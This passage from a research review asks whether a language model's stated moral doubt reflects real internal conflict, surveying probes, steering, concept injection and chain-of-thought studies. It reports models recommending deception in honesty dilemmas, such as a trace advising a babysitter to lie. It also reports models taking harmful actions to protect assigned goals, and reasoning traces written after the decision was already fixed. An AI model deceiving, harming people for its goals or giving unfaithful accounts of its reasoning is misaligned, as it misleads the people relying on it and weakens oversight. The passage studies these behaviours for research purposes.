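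Noise also contributes to the remainder, because each dilemma probe had over 2,000 weights to set from only 16 pairs of texts. The choice of texts can matter too. In the same paper, Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the directions for the single values from 30 vignettes that psychologists had validated. For the value that matched best, the old and new directions had a cosine of 0.21, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Squaring 0.21 gives 0.04, so the old direction left 96% of the new one unexplained, even though neither set of texts was about dilemmas. This comparison isn't an exact benchmark, because it used only five vignettes per value, a larger model and a simpler way of finding directions, but it shows that a large remainder can arise without any tension.

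The equal shares are weak evidence too. Each dilemma direction summarises all the stories about one pair of values, and every story mentions both. The shares would come out about equal even if one value clearly outweighed the other in each story, as long as it wasn't always the same one. A better comparison would use stories in which both values support the same action, such as a nurse who relieves a patient's pain at once because the protocol requires it. If a probe could tell those stories from the dilemmas, even when the style and wording changed, that would be stronger evidence that its direction represents tension.

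### Representing a dilemma and being in one

Even a perfect detector of tension in a model's activations wouldn't show that the model itself has a conflict, because the model could be representing someone else's dilemma. A lecturer can explain Agamemnon's dilemma over whether to sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail without being torn. A model is in a dilemma, in the functional sense, only if both considerations are influencing a choice it is making.

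Reblitz-Richardson recorded the models' activations as they read the sentences but didn't ask them what anyone should do, so the models weren't making a decision. In the nurse's case, the decision had already been made.

In the fraud case, either condition can hold without the other. A model might have a strong internal signal meaning "this sets honesty against a child's welfare" while only honesty affects its recommendation, as with weights of +2 and 0. If that signal led it to write "I'm torn", the reply would misdescribe the model's own state, even though it described the worker's problem quite well. Conversely, if the worker only asked for a short email to the personnel department and mentioned the sick child in passing, few readers would call the request a dilemma, but honesty and care could still pull the draft in different directions.

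Looking at a model that does have to choose helps but doesn't settle the question. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) listed the neurons that were most active on 54 moral prompts, using a tool that attaches an AI-written description to each neuron. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. On trolley problems, the highest-ranked of these was typically third in the list, compared with ninth on the other dilemmas and role-plays. Other prominent descriptions related to the prompt's setting, such as the mechanism that diverts the trolley.

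Dasdan and colleagues warn against treating either figure as a measure of importance. A neuron can be very active and contribute nothing to the verdict, and a child's welfare can affect the verdict through neurons whose descriptions never mention ethics. Of the 31 trolley answers, 11 gave no definite recommendation. The study collected only one answer per prompt and made no interventions, so it can't link the lack of a recommendation to anything in the activations.

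### Turning moral considerations up and down

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did intervene on activations, in 14 models from four families and for five of the six values (all but liberty). To find a direction for care, for example, they averaged the activations on about 200 short scenes involving care and subtracted the average for scenes about mere social conventions. They then added or subtracted this direction, at up to 20% of the normal size of the activations, as the model answered a moral questionnaire.

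The answers moved roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Turning care up raised the model's score on the care questions, and turning it down lowered it. The same was true for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and value. The researchers also checked that steering didn't simply damage the models. In the 11 models tested, accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

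This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, but the figure of 68 out of 70 is a little inflated. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest positive response, provided the response was nearly linear. Small pushes often have roughly proportional effects whatever their direction, so a random direction might pass this test in at least one of several dozen layers. It would be more informative to compare the size of the effect with that of random directions.

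The size of the effect varied a lot between values. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a push towards care moved the answers almost six times as much as an equal push towards authority. The researchers got a stronger response on authority by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many narrower features, and pushing along the ten features closest to the authority direction. This method worked better than the original directions in 17 of 20 comparisons across four models. Someone looking for conflict could therefore mistake a poorly chosen direction for a value that has little influence on the model.

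The questionnaire can't show conflict, because its questions don't make the model choose between values. The closest the study comes to testing for conflict is with a direction in the model's activations that runs from authority to care. Pushing along it changed answers to a separate values questionnaire in the way psychological theory predicts in 64 of 84 cases, though some of the measures overlapped. It changed the models' stated political views as predicted in only 4 of 14 cases. But pushing along this direction strengthens care and weakens authority at the same time, so if a choice changes, the researcher can't tell whether both values were affecting it or only one.

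A direction for care may also represent other kinds of value. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that the directions for moral, grammatical and economic value lay very close together in almost all the models tested. Turning down "harm to the child" might therefore make the whole message seem less bad, or even less well written. Subtracting the scenes about social conventions, as Yu and colleagues did, should remove some of this general disapproval, but perhaps not all of it, since cruelty is usually worse than bad manners.

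### A struggle that shows in the text

One kind of struggle in language models can be seen without probes, though it is unrelated to morality. Anthropic found it in the training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview and calls it "answer thrashing". The model settles on one word or number in its reasoning but writes another. It then points out the mistake, tries again and writes the same wrong answer, sometimes repeatedly, while expressing increasing anger or distress. It usually recovers, but occasionally it gives up and returns something like an empty list.

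Anthropic estimates that thrashing happens in about one transcript in 10,000. It earlier blamed wrongly labelled answers in the training data, but it has since seen thrashing on other content, such as variable names in code, and now suspects that memorised sequences are a broader cause. On that account, thrashing happens when a memorised sequence and the model's reasoning push towards different outputs.

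The activations changed along with the text. Anthropic measured them along directions it had found for various emotion concepts and averaged the results over 40 examples. Activation for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply at the first wrong answer, stayed high during the repeated attempts and returned to normal when the model recovered. Activation for "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern.

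A model's description of a struggle can coincide with both a real difficulty and a change in its activations. But the best evidence of competing tendencies here is that the model keeps writing a word it rejected in its reasoning. The fraud case has no comparable evidence, because a model can write "I'm torn" and then recommend reporting the fraud without contradicting itself.

The emotion readings are weaker evidence of internal conflict than they seem. They could partly reflect the angry words the model was writing, and an average can't show that every example followed the pattern. Similar readings can also occur without internal conflict. In another transcript, Anthropic gave the model a simple question that required a tool, but the tool was broken and returned nothing in 847 attempts. The "frustrated" reading peaked early and the "desperate" reading rose gradually, though the obstacle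 was the tool rather than a competing tendency in the model. Signs of distress in the activations during a moral dilemma could likewise have a cause other than internal conflict.

### The controls a convincing study would need

The central experiment would weaken the signal for each consideration separately while the model makes the choice. In the invented cases, halving each signal would change the chance that the model recommends reporting as follows.

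| Case | Contributions | No change | Child's signal halved | Honesty's signal halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close conflict | +5, −4.8 | 55% | 93% | 9% |
| Near indifference | +0.1, −0.1 | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Strong conflict, clear winner | +9, −7 | 88% | over 99% | 8% |
| Dilemma recognised, but only honesty counts | +2, 0 | 88% | 88% | 73% |

The choice moves substantially in opposite directions only in the two conflicts. The last row shows a model that represents a dilemma without being in one. It could score highly on any probe for tension, but turning down the child's signal would not change its choice.

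A null result in that column would be hard to interpret unless the researcher had already shown that the child's signal works. The researcher could test it on a question where the child's welfare is the only issue. If turning the signal down changes that answer but not the one in the fraud case, the model probably isn't weighing the child against honesty. If it changes neither answer, the researcher may have the wrong direction.

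The study would also have to find its signals without assuming the answer. The researcher should train both probes on the same type of question with the same type of label, so that a disagreement between them doesn't simply reflect a difference in training. The positions of the options should be swapped so that a probe for "care for the child" doesn't learn to detect "choose B" instead. The training texts should include stories where honesty and care agree and stories where they clash, in several styles. The researcher should choose the layer and direction on one set of dilemmas, then test them on another that includes paraphrases.

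Random directions of the same size would show how much any disturbance moves the choice, and a direction for grammatical quality would help show whether the effect is specific to the child. The same interventions should have little effect on non-moral choices. A test of general ability would show whether the interventions had damaged the model. Dasdan and colleagues propose a similar standard for moral reasoning in general: ethically relevant features should keep their causal role when only the framing changes.

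To test whether internal conflict correlates with indecision, researchers could compare scenarios of similar length, perplexity and ambiguity. Some should involve a strong conflict with a clear winner. These would have a high conflict score despite low choice entropy, while a score that tracked only difficulty or indecision would be low for them.

Finally, the result could depend on how the model gives its answer. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that models whose assigned goal conflicted with avoiding harm chose the harmful course more often when they acted through a software tool than when they picked from stated options in the same situation. A study of the fraud case should therefore measure the written advice the worker would receive, as well as a forced choice between "report" and "silence". If the model could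 file the report itself, the researcher would need to repeat the interventions while the model decides whether to file it.

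## Testing whether the internal state causes the report

Even if a researcher found that honesty and the child's welfare pushed a model's choice in opposite directions, the model might still have written "I'm torn" only because it had learned to use that phrase for dilemmas. To show that the internal state causes the report, the researcher has to change the state and see whether the report changes.

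### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective. The table shows how they apply to the fraud case.

| Criterion | What it requires | When "I'm torn" would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true of the model's state | Nothing strong opposes the choice, as with weights of +0.1 and −0.1 |
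| Grounding | The state causes the description, which would change if the state did | The model still says "I'm torn" after a researcher removes the child's influence on its choice |
| Internality | The influence doesn't run through text the model has already written | The model lists arguments on both sides and infers from the list that it is torn |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state, and doesn't just turn the state into words | Opposing considerations make "torn" a likely next word, but nothing in the model represents the opposition |

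A model's description of itself can be accurate without being grounded in its internal state. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training.

Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires internality. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that the state cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, and they attributed the whole description to mimicry. In another test, Gemini was running at a low temperature and correctly judged this from the consistency of its own answers. They call this a minimal example of introspection, but it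 would fail Lindsey's internality criterion because the evidence was in the text. The invented reply to the office worker opens with "I'm torn", so the model can't have inferred its doubt from its own earlier sentences unless it wrote a reasoning trace first.

Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that accurate reports can't establish metacognitive representation, even when an internal state causes them. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could detect tampering reliably without monitoring itself in any richer sense. The office worker doesn't need that richer self-monitoring, though. If strong opposing considerations reliably caused the model to write "torn", and nothing else did, the word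 would be informative even if the mechanism were crude.

Singh and colleagues' other condition, privileged access, is harder to dismiss. It requires the report to depend on something in the model that nobody could work out from the input alone. They re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues in which the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The original team measured the relative strength of the two claims inside the model, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42–54% of the time. A simple classifier given only the input representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 48–57% of the time and at least matched the models in every comparison.

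A model can appear to report an internal conflict when the answer can be inferred from the question. In the fraud case, the model's stated doubt shows privileged access only if it tracks the model's own weights better than a guess by someone who has read only the message.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's method satisfies this condition by changing the activations without changing the text. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the bread pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

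With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models reported detecting one in 100 trials. A success counted only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have based the report on having already written about the concept. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

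These controls are good evidence that the altered activations caused the successful reports. In one failed trial, though, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". A model could likewise deny being torn while the child's situation was influencing its advice.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model replied that it was an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected a pattern representing "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model replied that it had meant to say the word. So models can sometimes draw on an earlier internal state when answering a later question, which a report of moral doubt may also require.

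### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the injected concept had shaped these guesses, they should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual but can't reliably identify it.

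A model could misreport moral doubt in the same way. It might detect that a choice was unusual and write "I'm torn" because people often say that about hard choices. An internal state would then have caused the words, but that state wouldn't be the conflict they describe.

Some of the detections may also have come from a general tendency to say yes. At one setting in the layer where detection worked best, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It still answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts.

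Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish tampering with their activations from an unusual prompt. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations directly. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. This is consistent with a detector that responds to anything unusual.

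Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found evidence that the detector is more selective than that. They showed three small models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked which position was affected. They scored only the first token of the answer. On average, the models located 44–66% of the injections, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When there was no injection, they correctly said so 63–89% of the time. When random patterns of the same size were injected instead, the models hardly ever located them and reported a position no more often than when nothing was injected.

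The comparison somewhat favors the concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 that the models located best but didn't select among the random patterns. The two findings are also compatible, since a model could respond to meaningful concepts that are out of place, but not to meaningless noise, without detecting whether a concept came from the prompt or from an injection.

### A trained threshold for reporting

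A model may not report a change even when it has registered one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced this to internal features in Gemma 3 27B that promote "No" as the default answer to the question about injected thoughts. An injection activates earlier features that suppress these "gates", which allows the model to answer "Yes". Similarly, in the three models Zou and colleagues studied, one small group of components affected whether the model reported a change and another affected which position it named. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the models reported changes much less often, even if the second group still carried the position.

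Training appears to set this threshold. Macar and colleagues followed an open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, through its training stages. It could distinguish injections from ordinary trials only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In their tests on Gemma, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

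The prompt can also move the threshold. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally denied injections, although its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detecting them. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false-positive rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

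If training can teach a model to deny injected thoughts by default, it could also teach a model to say "there are considerations on both sides" by default. How often the model hedges would then depend on this default as well as on its internal conflicts. A safer test would hold the prompt constant and measure how much the hedging changes when the internal conflict changes.

### Ratings before and after the question

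A researcher could try to measure how torn a model is by asking it for a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether a model's ratings of its own states track something that was there before the question. They trained probes for four affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, the researchers asked it to rate each state from 0 to 9, for instance how happy it was "right now". They left these questions out of the conversation that followed, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones.

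They took one probe reading over the reply that preceded the question and another just as the model began its answer. Eight models and four states gave 32 combinations to test.

| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with a significant positive link to the rating | 13 | 19 |
| Average share of the rating's variance explained in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |

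Asking the question also changed the internal state. The probe's reading differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its reading after the user's real next message. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted the reading just as much, so the shift wasn't specific to questions about feelings. Both questions asked for only a number, and switching from conversation to a one-digit answer may have been enough to cause the shift.

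These results favour the view that models compose some reports when asked. The rating mostly followed activations that formed as the model processed the question. If the model had been reporting a state it was already in, the earlier reading should have predicted the rating reasonably well. A model asked "How torn are you?" might also compose its answer on the spot, and we would then learn little from its answer about the conflict that had shaped its advice.

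The rating does have some basis in the model's internal state, however. Steering along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the probe for the state being rated was the one most closely associated with the rating in only nine of them. Martorell and Bianchi also point out that the later reading comes from the same activations that produce the rating, so the probe may partly be detecting the rating itself.

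The study didn't test moral conflict, which might behave differently. A model's level of interest may drift during a conversation, but when someone asks about doubt, the worker's message is still available for the model to weigh again. An answer composed on request could then be accurate if the model weighed the message much as it did the first time. The result is also weaker evidence about a model that writes "I'm torn" unprompted, since no rating question has displaced anything.

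### Confidence stored before anyone asks

Factual confidence seems to work differently from these affective ratings. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or does so while answering and stores the result to retrieve later. The main tests used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions.

The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so those at the line break can't reflect the request. Yet steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence. This effect peaked in layers 21–25, while steering at the last token of the prompt worked best in layers 30–35. One would expect this order if the model stored its confidence first and retrieved it later.

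Kumaran and colleagues then copied the line-break activations from a question the model was unsure about into one it was sure about. The model's stated confidence fell more than when they copied activations between two questions it was sure about. The stored signal also predicted the confidence rating better than the probabilities of the answer's tokens alone, so the rating wasn't just a measure of how readily the model produced the answer.

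So a request for a rating doesn't always lead a model to invent one. The stored signal concerned a specific answer the model had just given, which may explain why it persisted when the model was asked for a rating, while the affective states Martorell and Bianchi studied did not. Doubt about the answer "report it" could persist in the same way as factual confidence. Even then, the stored value might not distinguish conflict from indifference.

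### Weights taught through choices

A researcher could check a report of conflict more easily if they knew how much weight the model gave each consideration. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, arranged this for ordinary preferences, using a method that Plunkett and colleagues had developed. They invented preferences for 100 characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines according to hidden weights for noise, price and three other attributes. The weights were random, so no one could infer them from common sense.

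Qwen3-32B learned only from examples of which option each character chose. The researchers never told it the attribute weights or trained it to describe them. They then estimated its weights from its choices and asked it, in separate conversations, how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the estimated and reported weights.

| | Training step 1,000 | Training step 3,000 |
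|---|---|---|
| Correlation between hidden weights and choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between choices and reports (faithfulness) | about 0.25 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model already chose well but described its choices badly. Its descriptions became accurate later, even though it was still trained only on choices. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well, but their descriptions never became accurate in the same way. Two of them gave descriptions that correlated negatively with their choices.

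A faithful report could still have a different cause from the choice it describes. To test for a shared cause, Atkinson and colleagues trained small add-ons to the early and late versions of the model, with each add-on learning one new character's preferences. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the choice and, separately, to the report. Attribution similarity is the cosine between these two lists of contributions.

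Suppose an add-on has three parts that contribute 3, 1 and 0 to the choice. If they contribute 2, 1 and 1 to the report, the similarity is 0.90, because mostly the same parts are doing the work. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3, it is 0.10. (These numbers are invented.)

The average was 0.34 in 32 faithful models and 0.08 in 32 unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38, while in the unfaithful ones the contributions to the choice peaked at layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough for later layers to turn them into words.

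They also tested the shared cause directly. They ranked the parts of each add-on by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and ran the other task. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's report of its weights can share a cause with its choices, but it concerns groups of models. The two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is ungrounded. A model with a low score could also be what the paper calls a "correct confabulator", which gives the right description for the wrong reasons.

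The faithfulness measure ignores overall strength, as do stated weights that have to add up to 100. A model that reported every weight at a tenth of its true size would still get a perfect score.

Outside such a controlled setting, even a consistent report may be inaccurate. Anthropic had an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, assess two intermediate versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred. But among harmless tasks, its stated preferences only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

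Eleos also found that whenever the model reported introspecting, it added that it couldn't verify its self-reports. Because this disclaimer accompanies every such report, readers can't use it to identify the inaccurate ones.

### An experiment with known moral weights

None of these studies tested whether stated moral doubt follows a moral conflict. An experiment could do so by combining several of their methods. The researcher would write a large set of dilemmas like the fraud case and score each from 0 to 1 for how serious the wrongdoing is and how serious the child's need is. Each score would then be multiplied by a hidden weight to give its contribution. For example, if both scores were 0.5, weights of 10 for honesty and −9.6 for the child would give contributions of +5 and −4.8, as in the close conflict.

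The model would learn only from the dilemmas and one-word answers, "report" or "silence". The researcher should draw each answer at random, with probabilities set by the contributions. For example, contributions of +5 and −4.8 should produce "report" 55% of the time. If the answer were "report" every time the contributions narrowly favored it, the model would learn to choose firmly even in close cases and would have little wavering to describe. The training also shouldn't assign the weights to a character such as Gregor Samsa, because an accurate report might then reflect knowledge about him rather than about the model's own choice.

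The most important step would be to train many copies of the model, each with different weights, and show them all the same message from the office worker. The table lists four copies' accurate answers to two questions.

| Contributions in this copy | "How often would you recommend reporting?" | "How strong were the reasons on the weaker side?" |
|---|---|---|
| +5, −4.8 | 55% | Strong |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 50% | Negligible |
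| +9, −7 | 88% | Very strong |
| +2, 0 | 88% | There were none |

The researcher needs the second question because the first can't distinguish conflict from indifference or from a mild preference.

An outside reader who saw only the message would predict the same doubt from every copy. Every copy would also express the same doubt if doubt were a learned habit that they all shared. If stated doubt varied with the copies' moral weights, neither the text nor a shared habit of hedging could explain the variation. Some of the original model's moral leanings would probably survive the training, so the researcher should compare stated doubt with weights estimated from each copy's choices on new dilemmas. If the true correlation between those weights and stated doubt were 0.4, the researcher would need about 47 copies for an 80% chance of detecting it.

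A rating question can disturb the model's internal state, so the researcher should first collect ordinary advice and score the hedges in it. The researcher could then ask the two questions in separate conversations, so that the advice can't influence either answer and the answers can't influence each other.

A match would still not show that the conflict caused the report. A copy might have learned a fact about itself, such as "I care a lot about children", and inferred how torn it ought to be. To test for this, the researcher could turn down the child's signal while the copy gives its advice. If the conflict causes the report, the copy should say it is less torn as its advice shifts towards reporting, but if the copy is relying on the remembered fact, its answer should stay the same. Turning down random directions would again serve as a control.

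Kumaran and colleagues' swapping method allows a more specific test. The researcher would pick two dilemmas on which one copy recommends reporting 88% of the time, the first with contributions of +9 and −7 and the second with +2 and 0. After the copy has written "report" in the second dilemma, the researcher would replace the activations that follow this word with those from the first, then ask about the weaker side. If the copy now said there were strong reasons for silence, it must have stored some sign of the conflict before the question. Swaps between two dilemmas with the same contributions would show how much of the effect came from the swapping itself.

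A negative result would be hard to interpret if the researcher tested a single small model at one point in training, because Atkinson and colleagues' model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. The researcher should therefore test a large model at several checkpoints. A positive result would show that stated doubt can result from a conflict instilled by training, but an ordinary assistant's doubt might still have another cause. To test this, the researcher would have to estimate the ordinary assistant's weights by varying the fraud and the child's illness, then repeat the steering and the swaps.

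## Comparing written deliberation with the decision

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and on a moral question the trace often sets out both sides. In the fraud case, it might contain a paragraph on honesty, a paragraph on the sick child and the remark "this is a hard call". To find out whether the choice was close when the model wrote that remark, a researcher can interrupt the trace there, add something like "Therefore, the better option is", and read the probabilities the model gives to "report" and "silence". Doing this before the trace, at several points during it and at the end shows how the probabilities change.

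The table gives invented results for four models that write the same trace. Each figure is the chance that the model answers "report" if the researcher forces an answer at that point in the trace.

| Model | Before the trace | After the honesty paragraph | After the child paragraph | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled before it writes | 97% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Balanced throughout | 55% | 57% | 52% | 55% |
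| Swings with each paragraph | 55% | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| Decides while writing | 55% | 70% | 75% | 96% |

"This is a hard call" fits the balanced model and the model that swings, although the balanced model could be indifferent rather than conflicted. For the model that decides while writing, the remark describes the start of the trace better than the end. The settled model was never close to choosing silence, but it could still have a strong conflict in which one side clearly outweighs the other, because weights of +10.5 and −7 also give a 97% chance of reporting.

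### Dilemmas with a price on honesty

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) used forced answers on a large scale. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, wrote a set of dilemmas called DoubleBind, each with an honest option, a deceptive option and an adjustable penalty for honesty. In one, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise that ranges from $1,000 to $100,000. The team also added penalties for honesty to dilemmas from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. The models only had to recommend an option, so the study measures how often they advise deception rather than how often they deceive.

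The researchers measured each choice in two ways. In one, they recorded the model's probabilities for the two options immediately after the dilemma. In the other, the model reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length, before choosing. The main tests used six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

When the models answered immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and their preference for it tended to weaken as the consequences of being honest got worse. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model trained to reason, also became more honest, but setting its reasoning to low, medium or high made almost no difference. People seem to differ from the models, since experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite found that time pressure made people more honest.

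### What a reader can tell from the trace

If a trace builds a case for the recommendation, a reader should be able to guess the recommendation from it. Yuan and colleagues tested this with traces from Gemma 3 27B, split evenly between the two recommendations. They cut each trace just before it revealed the decision, which left almost 1,000 words on average, and had Gemini 3 Flash guess the recommendation. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest and about 53% of the time when it was deceptive. Gemma nevertheless gave its chosen option a probability above 0.9 in both groups.

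In one example, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents find the wrapper. Gemma's trace describes this as "a genuinely tough ethical and practical dilemma", lists the pros and cons of each option, and then recommends that the babysitter claim to have eaten the sandwich. Gemma's other traces follow much the same order, so they read more like balanced overviews than arguments for either side.

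The traces were more informative than the paper suggests when it describes 53% as no better than chance. A rater who guessed "deceptive" 53% of the time without reading anything would have correctly identified only 47% of the honest recommendations. With equal numbers of deceptive and honest recommendations, the reported figures imply that a guess of "deceptive" was correct about 95% of the time and a guess of "honest" about 67%. Roughly half of the deceptive traces revealed the decision, and the other half looked like traces that lead to honesty.

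The researchers repeated the test on three models using the first 1,000 words of each trace, which sometimes included the decision. Raters then identified 70–81% of the deceptive recommendations and 93–99% of the honest ones.

Gemma's high probabilities don't show that it was sure all along, because the researchers measured them after the trace. The forced answers during the trace are better evidence. When reasoning reversed a model's immediate answer, the model settled on its final choice long before it stopped writing. Often the instruction to reason changed the answer before the model had written anything. A model can therefore keep weighing both sides in its trace after its choice has settled.

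Changes of direction in a trace may be more informative than a list of pros and cons. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of traces and pick the one that led more directly from its opening to its conclusion. It picked traces that ended in honesty in 68% of comparisons on average. Answers forced partway through a trace also changed sides more often when the trace ended in deception. These results fit the idea that a model's choice is less stable when its written reasoning wavers, but confirming this would require comparing the written reasoning with the forced answers within each trace.

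### Stable and unstable answers

Yuan and colleagues explain the effect of reasoning partly by how stable the answers are. On their account, honest answers occupy a large region of the model's possible internal states, and deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions. They call deception metastable, meaning that the model stays in a deceptive state if undisturbed, but a small disturbance can move it out. Each new word of reasoning changes the model's state slightly, so a model that starts with a deceptive answer tends to drift into the honest region.

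Several tests support this. Deceptive recommendations flipped much more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled a new trace or added random noise to the activations during reasoning. Noise had little effect when the models answered immediately. For pairs of traces with the same recommendation, the researchers gradually blended the final activations of one into those of the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the recommendation persisted throughout the blend for every honest pair but was lost at some point for about one in six deceptive pairs. In OLMo-3 7B, it was lost for half of the deceptive pairs, while in two 4-billion-parameter models it was never lost.

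Some of the difference in flip rates would arise without any special geometry, because random changes flip the rarer answer more often, as with the Reddit verdicts. A model that answered at random, with an 80% chance of choosing the honest option, would flip 80% of its deceptive answers when asked again and 20% of its honest ones. The blending results are harder to explain by random changes, but they vary a lot between models.

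Whatever the explanation, the tests with new traces matter for interpreting stated doubt. A model can be very sure of its choice at the end of every trace and still reach different choices in different traces. Suppose it writes five traces about the fraud, three ending with a 95% preference for reporting and two with a 95% preference for silence. Its choice entropy is only 0.29 bits at the end of any one trace, but 0.98 bits across all five. "I'm torn" would fairly describe the model's position before it started writing, but not when it answered.

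### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to look for a model's decision before its trace begins. They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. One task, judging whether an everyday behaviour was acceptable, was close to moral judgement. The others were about anachronisms, sports and logical deduction.

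The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Just before the reasoning began, the AUC was at least 0.993 in every model for questions about acceptable behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning made little difference to accuracy on the behaviour task but helped most of the models with logic. So the models seem to have had an answer about the behaviour before they started writing, and to have worked out many of the logical answers as they wrote.

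However, questions about everyday behaviour often have an obvious answer, so the probe may have detected how bad the behaviour sounded rather than a decision. Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than equally strong steering in other directions, so the signal probably had some influence. But Cox and colleagues continued steering while the model gave its final answer, which could have changed the answer directly. When they tried the method on a model trained to reason, it rarely changed the answer.

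*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) also reports early decisions in two models trained to reason, though these decisions were about whether to use a software tool, not about moral questions. Probes predicted the choice before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. At the strongest settings, steering flipped 11–79% of the choices (the abstract says 7–79%), depending on the model, the questions and which choice it pushed towards. A steering direction from an unrelated task flipped none.

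The traces often contained reasons for the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. The model originally explained that it couldn't play the song. Under steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

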